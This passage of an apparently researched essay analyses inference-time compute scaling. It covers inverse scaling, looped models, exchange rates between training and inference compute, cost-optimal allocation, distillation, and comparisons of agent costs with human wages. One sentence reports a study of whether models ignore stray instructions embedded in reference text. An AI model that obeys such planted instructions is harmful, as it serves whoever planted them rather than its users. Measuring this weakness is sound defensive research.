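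Nobody could gain those 10 points in practice, because finding the right place to stop requires knowing the correct answer. Forcing an answer after every step also gives the model many chances to guess correctly, as repeated sampling does. Caldarella and colleagues reply that lucky guesses should be more common on multiple-choice questions, where the effect was weaker. Methods that stop a model early cut redundant reasoning by up to half but didn't prevent harmful reasoning.

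Inverse scaling is when a score falls as compute rises. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested nine reasoning models on tasks built to provoke it. In one task, models had to count the fruits in a prompt that mentioned an apple and an orange, along with up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent when it reasoned at length. In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Showing it a few students with their real grades largely corrected this.

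The researchers varied the length of the reasoning either by asking for a particular amount or by letting the model answer each question five times and comparing its shorter answers with its longer ones. The most dramatic result came from the second method, in which DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the fruit questions fell from 70 per cent for its shortest answers to 30 per cent for its longest. Accuracy didn't fall when the researchers set the length themselves, so the long answers may have been a sign that the model was already confused. The decline in Claude Opus 4 appeared under both methods, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning caused it.

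Gema and colleagues found no such decline on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, so the effect depends on the kind of task. Irrelevant material in the prompt is a common trigger. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added unrelated documents, old chat logs or misleading passages to questions from 11 datasets, and found that accuracy then declined as models reasoned for longer. Tools such as document search improved results on clean input but worsened them on noisy input. This matters for very large budgets because an agent that works for millions of tokens collects a lot of irrelevant text.

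Stronger models may resist the effect better. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested whether models ignore stray instructions inside a reference text. Reasoning made Alibaba's Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters worse at this but could help larger models. The length at which more reasoning starts to hurt also depends on the problem. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) puts it at about 2,000 tokens for easy problems and 8,000 for hard ones. Beyond that length, the extra text may contain little new thought. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes how accuracy first rises with length, then falls as the output becomes repetitive.

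Training can remove at least some of the decline. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that, in models that answer questions about sound, rewarding the quality of the reasoning as well as the final answer turned a loss from longer reasoning into a gain. But the best version peaked at 77.1 per cent with reasoning chains of only 35 to 40 tokens, so more compute still helped only over a short range.

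### A ceiling fixed in training

A model can also use more compute on each token instead of generating more tokens. A looped model passes its internal values through the same block of layers several times before it predicts the next token. The number of passes, T, can vary between queries without adding parameters.

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, trained such models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, varying the number of passes around a chosen average. They then ran the finished models with fewer or more passes and found that the prediction error followed

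L(T) = L∞ + Z·e^(−zT)

L∞ is the loss that the model approaches with unlimited passes, and Z and z are positive constants fitted to each model. Every extra pass removes the same fraction of the loss that remains above L∞, so the gains shrink much faster than they would with logarithmic returns. A model with 140 million parameters, trained with about eight passes, had a loss of 3.28 with one pass, 2.97 with four and 2.95 with eight.

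The gains stopped near the average number of passes used in training, at every model size tested. L∞ was also close to the loss that the team's separate training formula predicted for that number of passes. Extending the gains required training with more passes, which takes more training compute. For a model of fixed size, the best number of passes grew with roughly the 0.4th power of training compute. If that trend continued, ten times as many useful passes would take about 300 times as much training compute.

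This evidence suggests that looping improves results only over a limited range of inference compute. Prairie and colleagues caution that they studied only small models, and their tests measured text prediction and general knowledge more than long reasoning. Earlier work found that, on small artificial puzzles, looped models could keep improving when run for more loops than they were trained with.

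The newer models in the Institute's study showed no comparable ceiling on tasks with tools. Some were still improving after 10 million tokens, many times what their context can hold. This is probably because an agent gets new information each time it runs a program or a test, whereas another pass through the same layers only reprocesses the same input.

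## How much inference compute replaces how much training compute

A developer can often reach the same score either by training a model with more compute or by using more compute on each answer. The exchange rate is the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) of extra inference compute needed to make up for one OOM less training compute. At a rate of 1.5, a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 32 times as much compute per query to reach the same score.

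The rate applies only over the range in which the trade works, which researchers call its span. If a method stops helping after a hundredfold (2 OOM) increase in inference compute, then at a rate of 1.5 OOMs of inference per OOM of training, it can replace at most about 1.3 OOMs of training compute.

### Five techniques from before the reasoning models

The idea comes from Villalobos and Atkinson, who in 2023 drew curves of equal performance for several techniques, with training compute on one axis and compute per query on the other. They counted a trade as efficient if a small saving in one kind of compute required an increase less than six times as large in the other, with both changes measured in orders of magnitude.

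| Technique | Span in training compute | Span in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Overtraining (a smaller model, more data) | 1.2 OOMs | 0.7 OOMs |
| Pruning (removing parameters after training) | about 1 OOM | about 1 OOM |
| Tree search in Hex | 1.6 OOMs | 1.6 OOMs |
| Repeated sampling, few answers submitted | 1 OOM | 1.45 OOMs |
| Repeated sampling, every answer checked | 3 OOMs | 6 OOMs |

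Overtraining and pruning reduce inference compute but require more training. In pruning, the developer removes the least important parameters, retrains the rest and repeats. If each round removes 20 per cent of the remaining parameters, shrinking a model to a tenth of its size takes about ten rounds but only 4.5 times the training compute, because each round trains a smaller network.

The other techniques save training compute by spending more on inference. The figures for repeated sampling come from AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests. When AlphaCode could submit only ten of its solutions, 1.45 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of extra inference compute replaced one OOM of training compute, and then the gains stopped. When it could submit every solution, extra inference kept replacing training over an estimated six OOMs of inference. Villalobos and Atkinson had little confidence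 in that estimate because it extends the fitted curve over twice the range of the data, and because the performance of Minerva, Google's mathematics model, levelled off even when every answer counted. Brown and colleagues later ran 10,000 attempts per problem, which covers four of the six OOMs.

From these results, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how much training compute extra inference could replace for a model like GPT-4. On most language tasks, 1 to 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of extra inference compute would replace about one OOM of training compute. On tasks that involve a series of reasoning steps or can be split into easier parts, 2 to 3 OOMs would replace about two. Where answers are easy to check, 5 to 6 OOMs would replace three or four. They did not expect extra inference to replace training on tasks that depend on specific facts or narrow skills, such as knowing which words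 rhyme.

Combining techniques extends the span if they work in different ways. In Hex, combining overtraining with tree search gave a span almost equal to the sum of their separate spans. Overtraining and pruning probably don't combine well, since both make the model smaller. Search and repeated sampling probably don't either, since both run the model many times. Without a low-compute way to check answers, Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations to save at most 2 to 3 orders of magnitude, which is one GPT generation or a little more.

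Their estimates leave out lengthening the chain of thought, which later became the most important technique. In 2023 people either used a chain of thought or didn't, and there was too little data on chains of different lengths to draw a curve.

### The rate among recent models

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, used models that reason at length to estimate how much inference compute replaces a given amount of training compute. He did the work on a fellowship at MIRI, whose governance team has proposed banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and he wanted to know whether extra inference could get around such a limit.

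He matched Epoch AI's estimates of training compute to test results from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. He then grouped the models by training compute, in bands half an order of magnitude wide, and by the number of tokens they generated, in eight bands. For each combination, he averaged the ten best scores.

To score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens for the whole benchmark, while the models with more training compute needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), but the ratio of these token counts is about 14, or 1.16 OOMs. On a test of reasoning over long documents, the difference was about one OOM.

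All of these figures fall between 1 and 2, the range Villalobos and Atkinson gave for most language tasks. They also agree with a rule of thumb in Ord's Forethought essay on governance, which counts each OOM of inference as 0.7 OOMs of pretraining, a rate of 1.4. Ord based the rule on the work of Jones and of Villalobos and Atkinson, so it is not independent support. A later version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord 2025), instead equates ten times as much inference with 3 to 10 times as much pretraining, a rate between 1 and 2.

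Ruiloba Portilla's estimate is less precise than its decimal suggests. Two models in bands nominally one OOM apart can differ by 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs in training compute, so a gap of 1.16 OOMs in tokens is compatible with rates from about 0.8 to 2.3 OOMs of tokens per OOM of training compute. For most closed models, the training compute is also an estimate.

He also counted tokens instead of compute, but a larger model uses more compute per token. When developers increase parameters and data together, ten times the training compute gives about 3.2 times as many parameters, so a gap of 1.4 OOMs in tokens would be only 0.9 OOMs in compute. The correction is smaller for models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

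The smaller models also differ from the larger ones in more than size. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the larger models used at most 560 tokens per question and the smaller ones at most 8,100. The larger models were therefore answering briefly, while the smaller ones had probably been through reasoning training. A small model that scores 70 per cent is also likely to be newer, with better data and algorithms. A developer who kept the training method the same but cut training compute tenfold would probably need a larger increase in tokens than these figures indicate to reach the same score.

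Ruiloba Portilla found that in every half-year period, the best scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens. But his curves join different models, so they show that the models that wrote the most were not the best, not that any one model stops improving as it writes more. The UK AI Security Institute varied each model's token budget separately and found that some models were still improving after 10 million tokens. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, the number of tokens used to reach the best score generally grew over time.

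His other main result is that models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. The open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b allow a cleaner test because OpenAI developed both and released them together. The larger one took nine times as much training compute, though it uses only 1.4 times as many parameters per token. It scored higher at every budget on every benchmark.

Longer reasoning helped the two models by different amounts. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model's score rose about five times as much as the smaller model's with each tenfold increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more. The larger model tended to gain more than the smaller one on harder benchmarks. Each rate of improvement comes from only two points, one for low and one for high reasoning effort, so the exact ratios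 mean little.

These slopes suggest that inference substitutes for training worst on hard, long tasks, though Ruiloba Portilla concludes the opposite. If a small model gains less from each extra OOM of inference on hard tasks, it needs more OOMs to catch up. Snell and colleagues also found that inference was a worse substitute on hard tasks when they compared a small model with one 14 times its size. In a mathematical model of best-of-n sampling from *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), more inference is likewise better than more training only when the task is easy enough and the reward model is good.

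### The cheapest split

An exchange rate makes it possible to work out how a developer should divide compute between training and inference. Let T be the training compute, I the inference compute per query and Q the number of queries the model will answer. If the rate r is constant, the system's ability is

ability = r·log T + log I

If a developer cuts training compute, T, tenfold, inference compute per query, I, must rise by r orders of magnitude to keep the model's ability the same. The developer wants to reach a given ability with the least total compute, T + QI, where Q is the number of queries.

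Suppose T rises by 1 per cent. The formula then lets I fall by r per cent with no loss of ability. The change costs 0.01 × T and saves 0.01 × r × QI, so it is worth making as long as rQI is larger than T. If rQI is smaller than T, the reverse change saves compute. The total is lowest where the two are equal:

QI = T / r

With r = 1.4, lifetime inference should use about 0.7 times as much compute as training, or 42 per cent of the total. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* derives the same rule and shows that it is not very sensitive to r, since training or inference should use over ten times as much compute as the other only if r is below 0.1 or above 10. If r is 0.9, the value after correcting for the compute used per token, lifetime inference should use 1.1 times as much compute as training.

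The best share for inference doesn't depend on the number of queries, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also notes, but the best budget for each query does. Combining the rule with the formula for ability gives

I ∝ Q^(−r/(1+r)) and T ∝ Q^(1/(1+r))

With r = 1.4, if a model has to answer a hundred times as many queries, the optimal inference compute per query falls about 15-fold and the optimal training compute rises about 7-fold. The table starts from a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP that will answer ten billion queries, and shows how to reach the same ability with the least total compute for other numbers of queries.

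| Queries | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute per query (FLOP) | Lifetime inference (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁶ | 4.9 × 10¹⁴ | 4.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 10 billion | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 7.1 × 10¹⁵ | 7.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 100 million | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 6.8 × 10²¹ | 4.9 × 10²¹ | 4.9 × 10²¹ |

For a model with 100 billion active parameters, 7.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP is about 36,000 tokens, a plausible length for a hard question today.

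The table also shows increasing returns to scale. Under this formula, doubling total compute allows 5.3 times as many queries at the same level of ability, because the developer can train a better model, which needs less inference per query, and can also run it more often. *Train once, deploy many* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) describes increasing returns as a general feature of AI.

The last row, for a question asked only once, is absurd. At the formula's optimum, inference would use compute on the scale of the training run. The model would have less than twice the training compute of GPT-2, and at GPT-2's size of 1.5 billion parameters, it would supposedly do as well by generating about 1.6 trillion tokens as a modern model does by generating 36,000.

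This fails because the formula assumes that ability keeps rising with log I. In practice a weak model reaches a plateau, either because it never produces the right answer or because nothing can identify the right answer among its outputs. Inference beyond the plateau uses more compute without adding ability, so the developer has to get the remaining ability from training.

If inference compute can usefully grow by only three OOMs from the second row of the table, training compute can fall by 2.1 OOMs, to about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. Answering the single question would then take 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the training compute. The best split for a rare question therefore puts far more compute into training than into inference, unless the method has a very long span.

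In practice the model has usually been trained already, so the formula no longer applies. How much inference compute to use then depends on where the plateau lies and what the answer is worth. The Forethought essay points out that a developer could use trillions of tokens on one question, as many as in pretraining, before the project's total compute rose noticeably.

The rate at which inference compute replaces training compute may not be constant even below the plateau. In the simplified mathematical model in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), more training leaves fewer very hard problems, so each further attempt helps more. This adds to the direct benefit of training, so the best split of compute shifts towards training until the effect levels off.

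Anthropic's compute spending allows a rough comparison with the rule. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, or 40 per cent of the total, close to the predicted 42. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, serving customers took at most 44 per cent of compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27 per cent a year later.

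These shares cover a whole company over a few months, while the rule concerns the lifetime of one model. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the two periods, and a company growing that fast trains its next models for far more queries than it currently serves. Research compute also includes experiments and the staff's own use of Claude. Anthropic also couldn't supply all the compute its customers wanted, which limited inference. So the close match in 2025 is weak evidence for the rule, and the lower share in 2026 is weak evidence against it.

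### Smaller models, trained for longer

T is a single number in the rule, but a developer also has to divide it between parameters and data. A model that will be used heavily should be smaller, and trained on more data, than it would be under the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

Developers have moved steadily toward training smaller models on more data. Meta trained its 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 2 trillion tokens, about 290 per parameter, or 14 times the Chinchilla ratio. Google trained Gemma 7B on 6 trillion tokens, about 43 times the ratio. Ruiloba Portilla finds that models have shrunk by roughly half every 15 months relative to the Chinchilla optimum for their training compute.

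Repeated sampling gives developers another reason to do this. For a fixed amount of inference compute, a model with a tenth of the parameters can make ten times as many attempts. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added a term for the number of attempts, k, to the Chinchilla formula:

L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

They fitted it to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, then looked for the best model under limits on both training compute (6ND) and inference compute (2Nk per token of the answer). With a second method, which predicts coverage directly from the spread of difficulty among the questions, the best models were even smaller.

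Tests of trained models confirmed that overtraining helped. With 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for training and 2 × 10⁹ FLOP per token for inference, the best overtrained model beat the best Chinchilla-style model on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters achieved 49.9 per cent coverage, compared with 27.3 per cent for one with 455 million. The smaller model was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and could make 27 attempts within the inference budget, while the larger one could make only two. After fine-tuning on three of the tasks, overtrained models still did better, though the best amount of overtraining was smaller.

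These tests measure coverage, which assumes a perfect verifier. If the answer were chosen only by vote, extra attempts would help less and the best model would be larger. Both kinds of model also did very badly on several tasks. For example, the best score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, was 0.14 per cent before fine-tuning.

Roberts and colleagues extend their curves to 10²⁵ FLOP, almost six orders of magnitude beyond their largest training run, so the direction of their result is more reliable than the amount of overtraining they recommend. Because they fix the training and inference budgets separately, their result shows what kind of model to train once a developer has chosen a split, but not how much of the total should go to inference.

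Villalobos and Atkinson calculated that overtraining could cut inference compute by only about a factor of five (0.7 orders of magnitude) before it required too much extra training compute. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that the smallest practical model has about 30 per cent of the Chinchilla-optimal number of parameters. He also cites research showing that below some size a model can't learn rare and complex tasks even with unlimited data, because common tasks use up its capacity. A developer who shrinks a model to get more attempts from the same compute may therefore make it unable to solve the hard problems the extra attempts were meant for.

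### Spending on inference once

All of these trades require the developer to pay for extra inference on every query. A developer can instead pay for it once, by running a model with a very large inference budget on many problems, keeping the best results and training the next model to produce them directly. The extra inference then becomes a training cost, spread over every later use of the new model.

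Ord calls this inference during training, as opposed to inference at deployment. The first can use much less compute per query. Suppose a developer makes 100 attempts at each of 10 million problems, with 100,000 tokens per attempt, for a total of 100 trillion tokens. Training on one good solution to each problem adds about 3 per cent to the compute. If the new model can match the old one's answers with 10,000 tokens instead of 100,000, the compute saved matches the extra compute used in training after about 1.1 billion queries, or about four days at 300 million queries a day.

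Anthony, Tian and Barber proposed this method in 2017 and called it expert iteration because a slow search acts as the expert that a neural network learns to imitate. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way the same year.

According to Ord, AlphaGo Zero played 25,000 games against itself between updates and reached 29 million games in 40 days, which implies about 1,160 rounds of self-play. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the world champion Lee Sedol. The final network had an Elo rating of 3,055, roughly that of a human professional, when it chose each move in a single pass without any search.

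With search, however, the same AlphaGo Zero network was rated 5,185, which was 2,130 points higher than without it. During training, the network had learned much of what earlier searches discovered. Training ended when the network could no longer get better at predicting the results of its own search. Using inference compute during training therefore made the network stronger on its own, without removing the benefit of search at deployment.

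In a language model, the expert would be the model with a long chain of thought, many attempts and a verifier. The next model would learn from the reasoning traces that led to correct answers, which is called distillation. Ordinary reasoning training is similar, since the model learns from its own successful attempts, but distillation can use a much stronger teacher than a single attempt, such as the best of a thousand.

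Inference compute could also ease the shortage of training data. Ord suggests using the best available model to write proofs and programs, testing them, and adding the good ones to the pretraining data. In fields without a clear test, the model could write many essays, revise them several times and keep only the most original and accurate. It could also grade existing human text and discard the worst.

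Developers do use parts of this method. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 describes one complete round. After a stage of reinforcement learning, the team had the model answer each problem several times and kept only the correct responses, about 600,000 in all. They then trained the original base model on these and 200,000 other examples, and applied reinforcement learning again.

DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples, which took a large model to produce, to train smaller open models that need much less compute to run. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent on AIME 2024 after this training, compared with 47 per cent when it learned from its own attempts through reinforcement learning.

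Training a smaller model to match a stronger one is easier than improving the best model, because a better teacher already exists. The evidence that training on model outputs also improves the best models is indirect. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI trained o3 partly on data from many runs of o1. o3 needed fewer tokens than o1 for the same score, which would be consistent with these reports, but more reinforcement learning could also explain it.

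Anthropic's spending is equally hard to interpret. At least two thirds of its compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. That could include a lot of data generation, but the filing doesn't give a separate figure for it. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, identifies "closing the loop" as the core of the company's business plan, but the phrase refers to AI systems improving AI systems in general, including by writing code and running experiments, so it is little evidence about this method in particular.

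In October 2025 Ord saw reason for doubt because no one had visibly succeeded in repeating the process many times with language models. DeepSeek's single round doesn't resolve this doubt, because AlphaGo Zero's strength came from more than a thousand rounds. Ord lists several ways the process could stall: the gains could level off after a few rounds, each new model might have to be larger than the last, or the rounds could take too long.

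Errors in checking are another obstacle. The rules of Go decide every game correctly, but most tests of a language model's work accept some wrong answers, and on hard problems the wrong answers accepted can far outnumber the correct ones. Training on them would teach the next model those mistakes, and that model would then produce the training data for its successor. The method should therefore go furthest in formal mathematics, where proof checkers avoid this problem.

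## What one answer can be worth

A simple economic argument suggests that inference budgets can't grow as far as training budgets did:

1. A developer pays for training once and uses the result on every later query, but someone has to pay for inference again on each query.
2. The returns to inference are logarithmic, so each equal gain costs ten times as much as the one before.
3. A buyer stops when the next gain is worth less than it costs.
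4. The budget for one query therefore can't rise by as many orders of magnitude as training compute did.

From GPT-2 to Grok 4, the compute of the largest training runs rose by about five OOMs. Logarithmic returns don't by themselves rule out a similar rise in inference. Suppose that each tenfold increase in spending, x, raises the chance of a correct answer by b, and that a correct answer is worth V dollars. The buyer's net gain is V·b·log₁₀(x) − x, which is largest when

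x = V·b / ln 10 ≈ 0.43·b·V

If b is 10 percentage points, the best budget is about 4 per cent of what the answer is worth. The buyer should spend 1 cent on an answer worth 23 cents and $43,000 on an answer worth $1 million. A method with half the slope halves both budgets, a drop of only 0.3 OOMs. As long as the returns stay logarithmic, sensible budgets vary as widely as the value of the answers, which runs from a few cents to many millions of dollars.

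METR (2026), a review of ways to measure ability against spending, describes a more general version. Each model has its own best level of spending, where one more dollar buys exactly a dollar's worth of improvement. A model whose score flattens early reaches that point early, no matter how valuable the answer is.

### Answers with many users

Inference costs money for every query, but not for every use of the answer. A plan for one person's holiday has one user, whereas a proof can be computed once and read by anyone. Spending on an answer that many people use resembles spending on training, because the cost is spread across them. Under the formula above, an answer that saves a million people one dollar each would justify a budget of $43,000.

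In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The disproof used algebraic number theory, a field distant from geometry. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, expects number theorists to examine other open problems in geometry as a result, so part of the answer's value lies in problems the model wasn't asked to solve.

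The value of an answer can also depend on what the answer is. Several experts told OpenAI that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been mathematically much richer than a counterexample, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Few people had looked hard for a counterexample, because the search was long and tedious and gave no sign of success along the way. An AI company can run such a search for the price of the tokens, without anyone having to risk part of a career by spending a year on it.

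An answer can be worth more to the world than anyone will pay for it. Mathematicians don't pay to use a theorem, so whoever pays for the computation gets only a small part of the benefit, perhaps as publicity. A drug company can keep more of the benefit because it can patent a drug. But when a model proposes a drug target, a molecule in the body that a drug might act on, the proposal is only a hypothesis. Testing it in the laboratory and in clinical trials takes years and costs far more than the search did. If the company can afford to test only three targets, a list of a hundred is worth little more than a list of three, unless the extra compute also improves the ranking.

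### When a small budget buys nothing

A benchmark averages many problems, but a buyer usually has only one, and the returns on one problem look different.

Suppose a correct answer is worth V dollars, and each attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with a known probability p. An attempt is worth making if p·V is greater than c. If it fails, p, V and c are unchanged, so the next attempt is worth making too. A buyer who knew p would either never start or continue until the model succeeded.

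In practice buyers don't know p, and each failure is evidence that it is low. Take again a set of problems whose success rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 in 10,000 to 1, and suppose a verifier recognises correct answers. The first attempt at a problem has an 11 per cent chance of success. After 10 failures, the next attempt has a 1.4 per cent chance. After 100 failures the chance is 0.24 per cent, and after 1,000 it is 0.05 per cent. If attempts cost $1 each, a buyer with an answer worth $1,000 should give up after about 340 failures. A buyer whose answer is worth more than $10,000 should never give up, because each attempt at even the hardest problem in the set has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.

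Separate attempts don't help if each one is too small to finish the job. A thousand $100 attempts cost as much as one $100,000 attempt, but if the problem takes $50,000 of connected work, all thousand will fail. When the UK AI Security Institute compared one long run with ten short ones on tasks with tools, it found a mild version of this effect.

The rule of stopping when the next gain is too small fails in such a case. A buyer who raises the budget in small steps sees no gain at $200, $1,000 or $10,000 and stops before reaching a budget that would have succeeded. The buyer instead has to weigh the full cost of a large attempt against its expected value. Spending $100,000 to seek an answer worth $1 million is a good bet if the chance of success is more than 10 per cent. That chance is hard to estimate when every cheaper attempt has failed.

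The value of reliability can also have a threshold. METR notes that going from 95 to 100 per cent reliability can be worth far more than going from 40 to 45. A company that has to check every result by hand at 95 per cent might stop checking at 99.9. The last few points, which take the most compute, may then also be the most valuable.

Long tasks create a further problem, because a mistake at any point can ruin the result. *Agent Economics* (2026) models an agent that completes a one-hour task half the time and faces the same risk in every hour. It completes a two-hour task about 25 per cent of the time and a four-hour task about 6 per cent. The four-hour task therefore takes 16 attempts on average instead of 2, and each attempt costs four times as much. Each success then costs 32 times as much as on the one-hour task, while a human would charge four times as much.

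On these assumptions, even an agent that costs 1/300 of a human's hourly wage stops being cheaper than the human on tasks longer than about eight hours. But if tests can confirm the work after each hour, the agent has to repeat only the hour that failed, and its cost grows in proportion to the length of the task, as the human's does. Very large budgets are therefore easiest to justify when a long problem can be split into parts that a verifier can check one by one.

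### What a human would charge

For work that people already do, most buyers won't pay more for an AI system than they would pay a person. They may make exceptions for speed or secrecy, or when no qualified person is available. But for routine work, the relevant number is the cost ratio, which is the AI system's cost divided by the human's.

METR's best-known measure, the 50 per cent time horizon, makes the comparison possible because it expresses task difficulty in human working time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long an expert needs for each task, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 per cent.

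The time horizons of new models had been growing exponentially for years, but METR did not publish what it cost to reach them. In December 2025, Ord tried to work this out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, using a METR chart that plotted time horizon against cost for a person and several models. The human line was nearly straight, because paying a person for an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as paying for a one-hour task. Each model's curve rose steeply and then flattened.

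Ord divided the cost of a task by its length, again measured in human time, to get an hourly rate. He called the point where this rate is lowest the model's "sweet spot". Before it, a 10 per cent larger budget lengthens the horizon by more than 10 per cent, and after it by less. He placed the saturation point where 10 per cent more money adds only 1 per cent to the horizon, and acknowledged that this cut-off is somewhat arbitrary.

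At their sweet spots, the models cost from $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 an hour for the human engineers. The models cost much more near their limits. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its plateau began. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, almost three times the human rate, and failed half the time.

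Models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord took this as moderate evidence that spending drove part of the trend in horizons, and that AI systems would be able to do tasks in principle before anyone could afford to use them for those tasks.

He also warned against relying on the prices. METR seemed to have estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from the costs of o1, an expensive model, so their true cost curves might be several times lower. A later METR chart, which used tokens instead of dollars, showed a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others. The sample was small, and Ord did not plot hourly cost against release date.

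### Bigger bills and longer tasks

Higher spending per query can simply mean that a model is doing more work. It brings AI closer to being too expensive only if it raises the AI's cost relative to a human's for the same task. Suppose an AI system does a one-hour task for $12 and a ten-hour task for $120, while a human charges $120 and $1,200. Spending per query has risen tenfold, but the AI still costs 10 per cent as much as the human, and nothing in this pattern prevents another tenfold increase. If the AI's cost for the ten-hour task is instead $1,200, it matches the human's, and the developer has used up a cost advantage that it can use only once.

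Ord notes that between GPT-2 and the models of 2025, parameter counts grew about 4,000-fold and tokens per task about 100,000-fold. Together, these imply that compute per task grew by as much as 8.6 OOMs, though the true figure is lower because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. That is more than training compute grew over a similar period. But GPT-2 could do software tasks that take a person a few seconds, while the later models could do tasks that take hours, so the cost of having a person do the task also rose by about three OOMs. Cheaper hardware and more efficient models offset much of the rest.

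Dividing Ord's hourly rates by $120 gives the cost ratio, so the rates already account for longer tasks. In his figures, the ratio ranged from 0.3 per cent for the cheapest models to 290 per cent for o3 at its limit. Whether it has risen from one generation to the next therefore depends on how accurately METR's curves measure cost, and there are two reasons to think they overstate the cost.

The curves show how a model would have scored if METR had cut off its runs at each level of spending. The models had no information about these cut-offs. A model working with a large budget may explore freely and submit its answer only at the end, so it would score poorly at a small budget even if it could have worked faster under that limit. Ord observed that some of the curves jump upwards at the very end for this reason. The curves are therefore not true cost frontiers, which would show the best result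 anyone could get for each amount. METR's later review recommends telling both humans and models their budget in advance, and adds that nobody knows how large the effect is.

Dividing by task length causes a separate distortion. The budget on the chart is a cap that applies to every task, including tasks much longer than the model's horizon. Some successes on those long tasks are expensive, and they raise the fitted horizon. Dividing the cap by the shorter horizon then overstates the model's hourly cost on tasks of that length, so Ord's figures for o3 and GPT-5 at their limits are best treated as upper bounds.

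### Where humans become the better deal

METR has since published cost data designed for this comparison. In July 2026 it introduced the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement (METR, 2026). The agent achieves more than the human at smaller budgets and less at larger ones.

The test case was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR concluded from interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by a language model that each further 1 per cent speedup takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

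Six AI models then worked on the same problem alone, each for up to five days and with up to $10,000. When METR repeated the measurements, the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The other runs had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the largest speedup, about 1.5 per cent, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1 per cent. The newer models' gains kept growing roughly with the logarithm of spending, into the thousands of dollars, but a human with $10,000 would have achieved a speedup of about 4 per cent.

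An agent that beats a human at $1,000 will not necessarily beat a human at $10,000 if it is run ten times. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so once one run has found them, the next has little to add. The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as mostly fiddling with settings, though he thought some were good.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If a 1 per cent speedup by a human costs $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls from $3,300 to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. Experiments on rented GPUs made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, so a $10,000 run typically included only $1,000 to $3,000 of inference. METR thinks a more economical set-up would lower the bill but probably not increase the largest speedup. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points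 out that METR did not test the newest models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

These results put a fairly low limit on what a buyer should spend on an agent for this task, but only because a better alternative is available. On a problem that humans have failed to solve for decades, another $10,000 of human labour may produce no progress.

### FrontierMath Erdős

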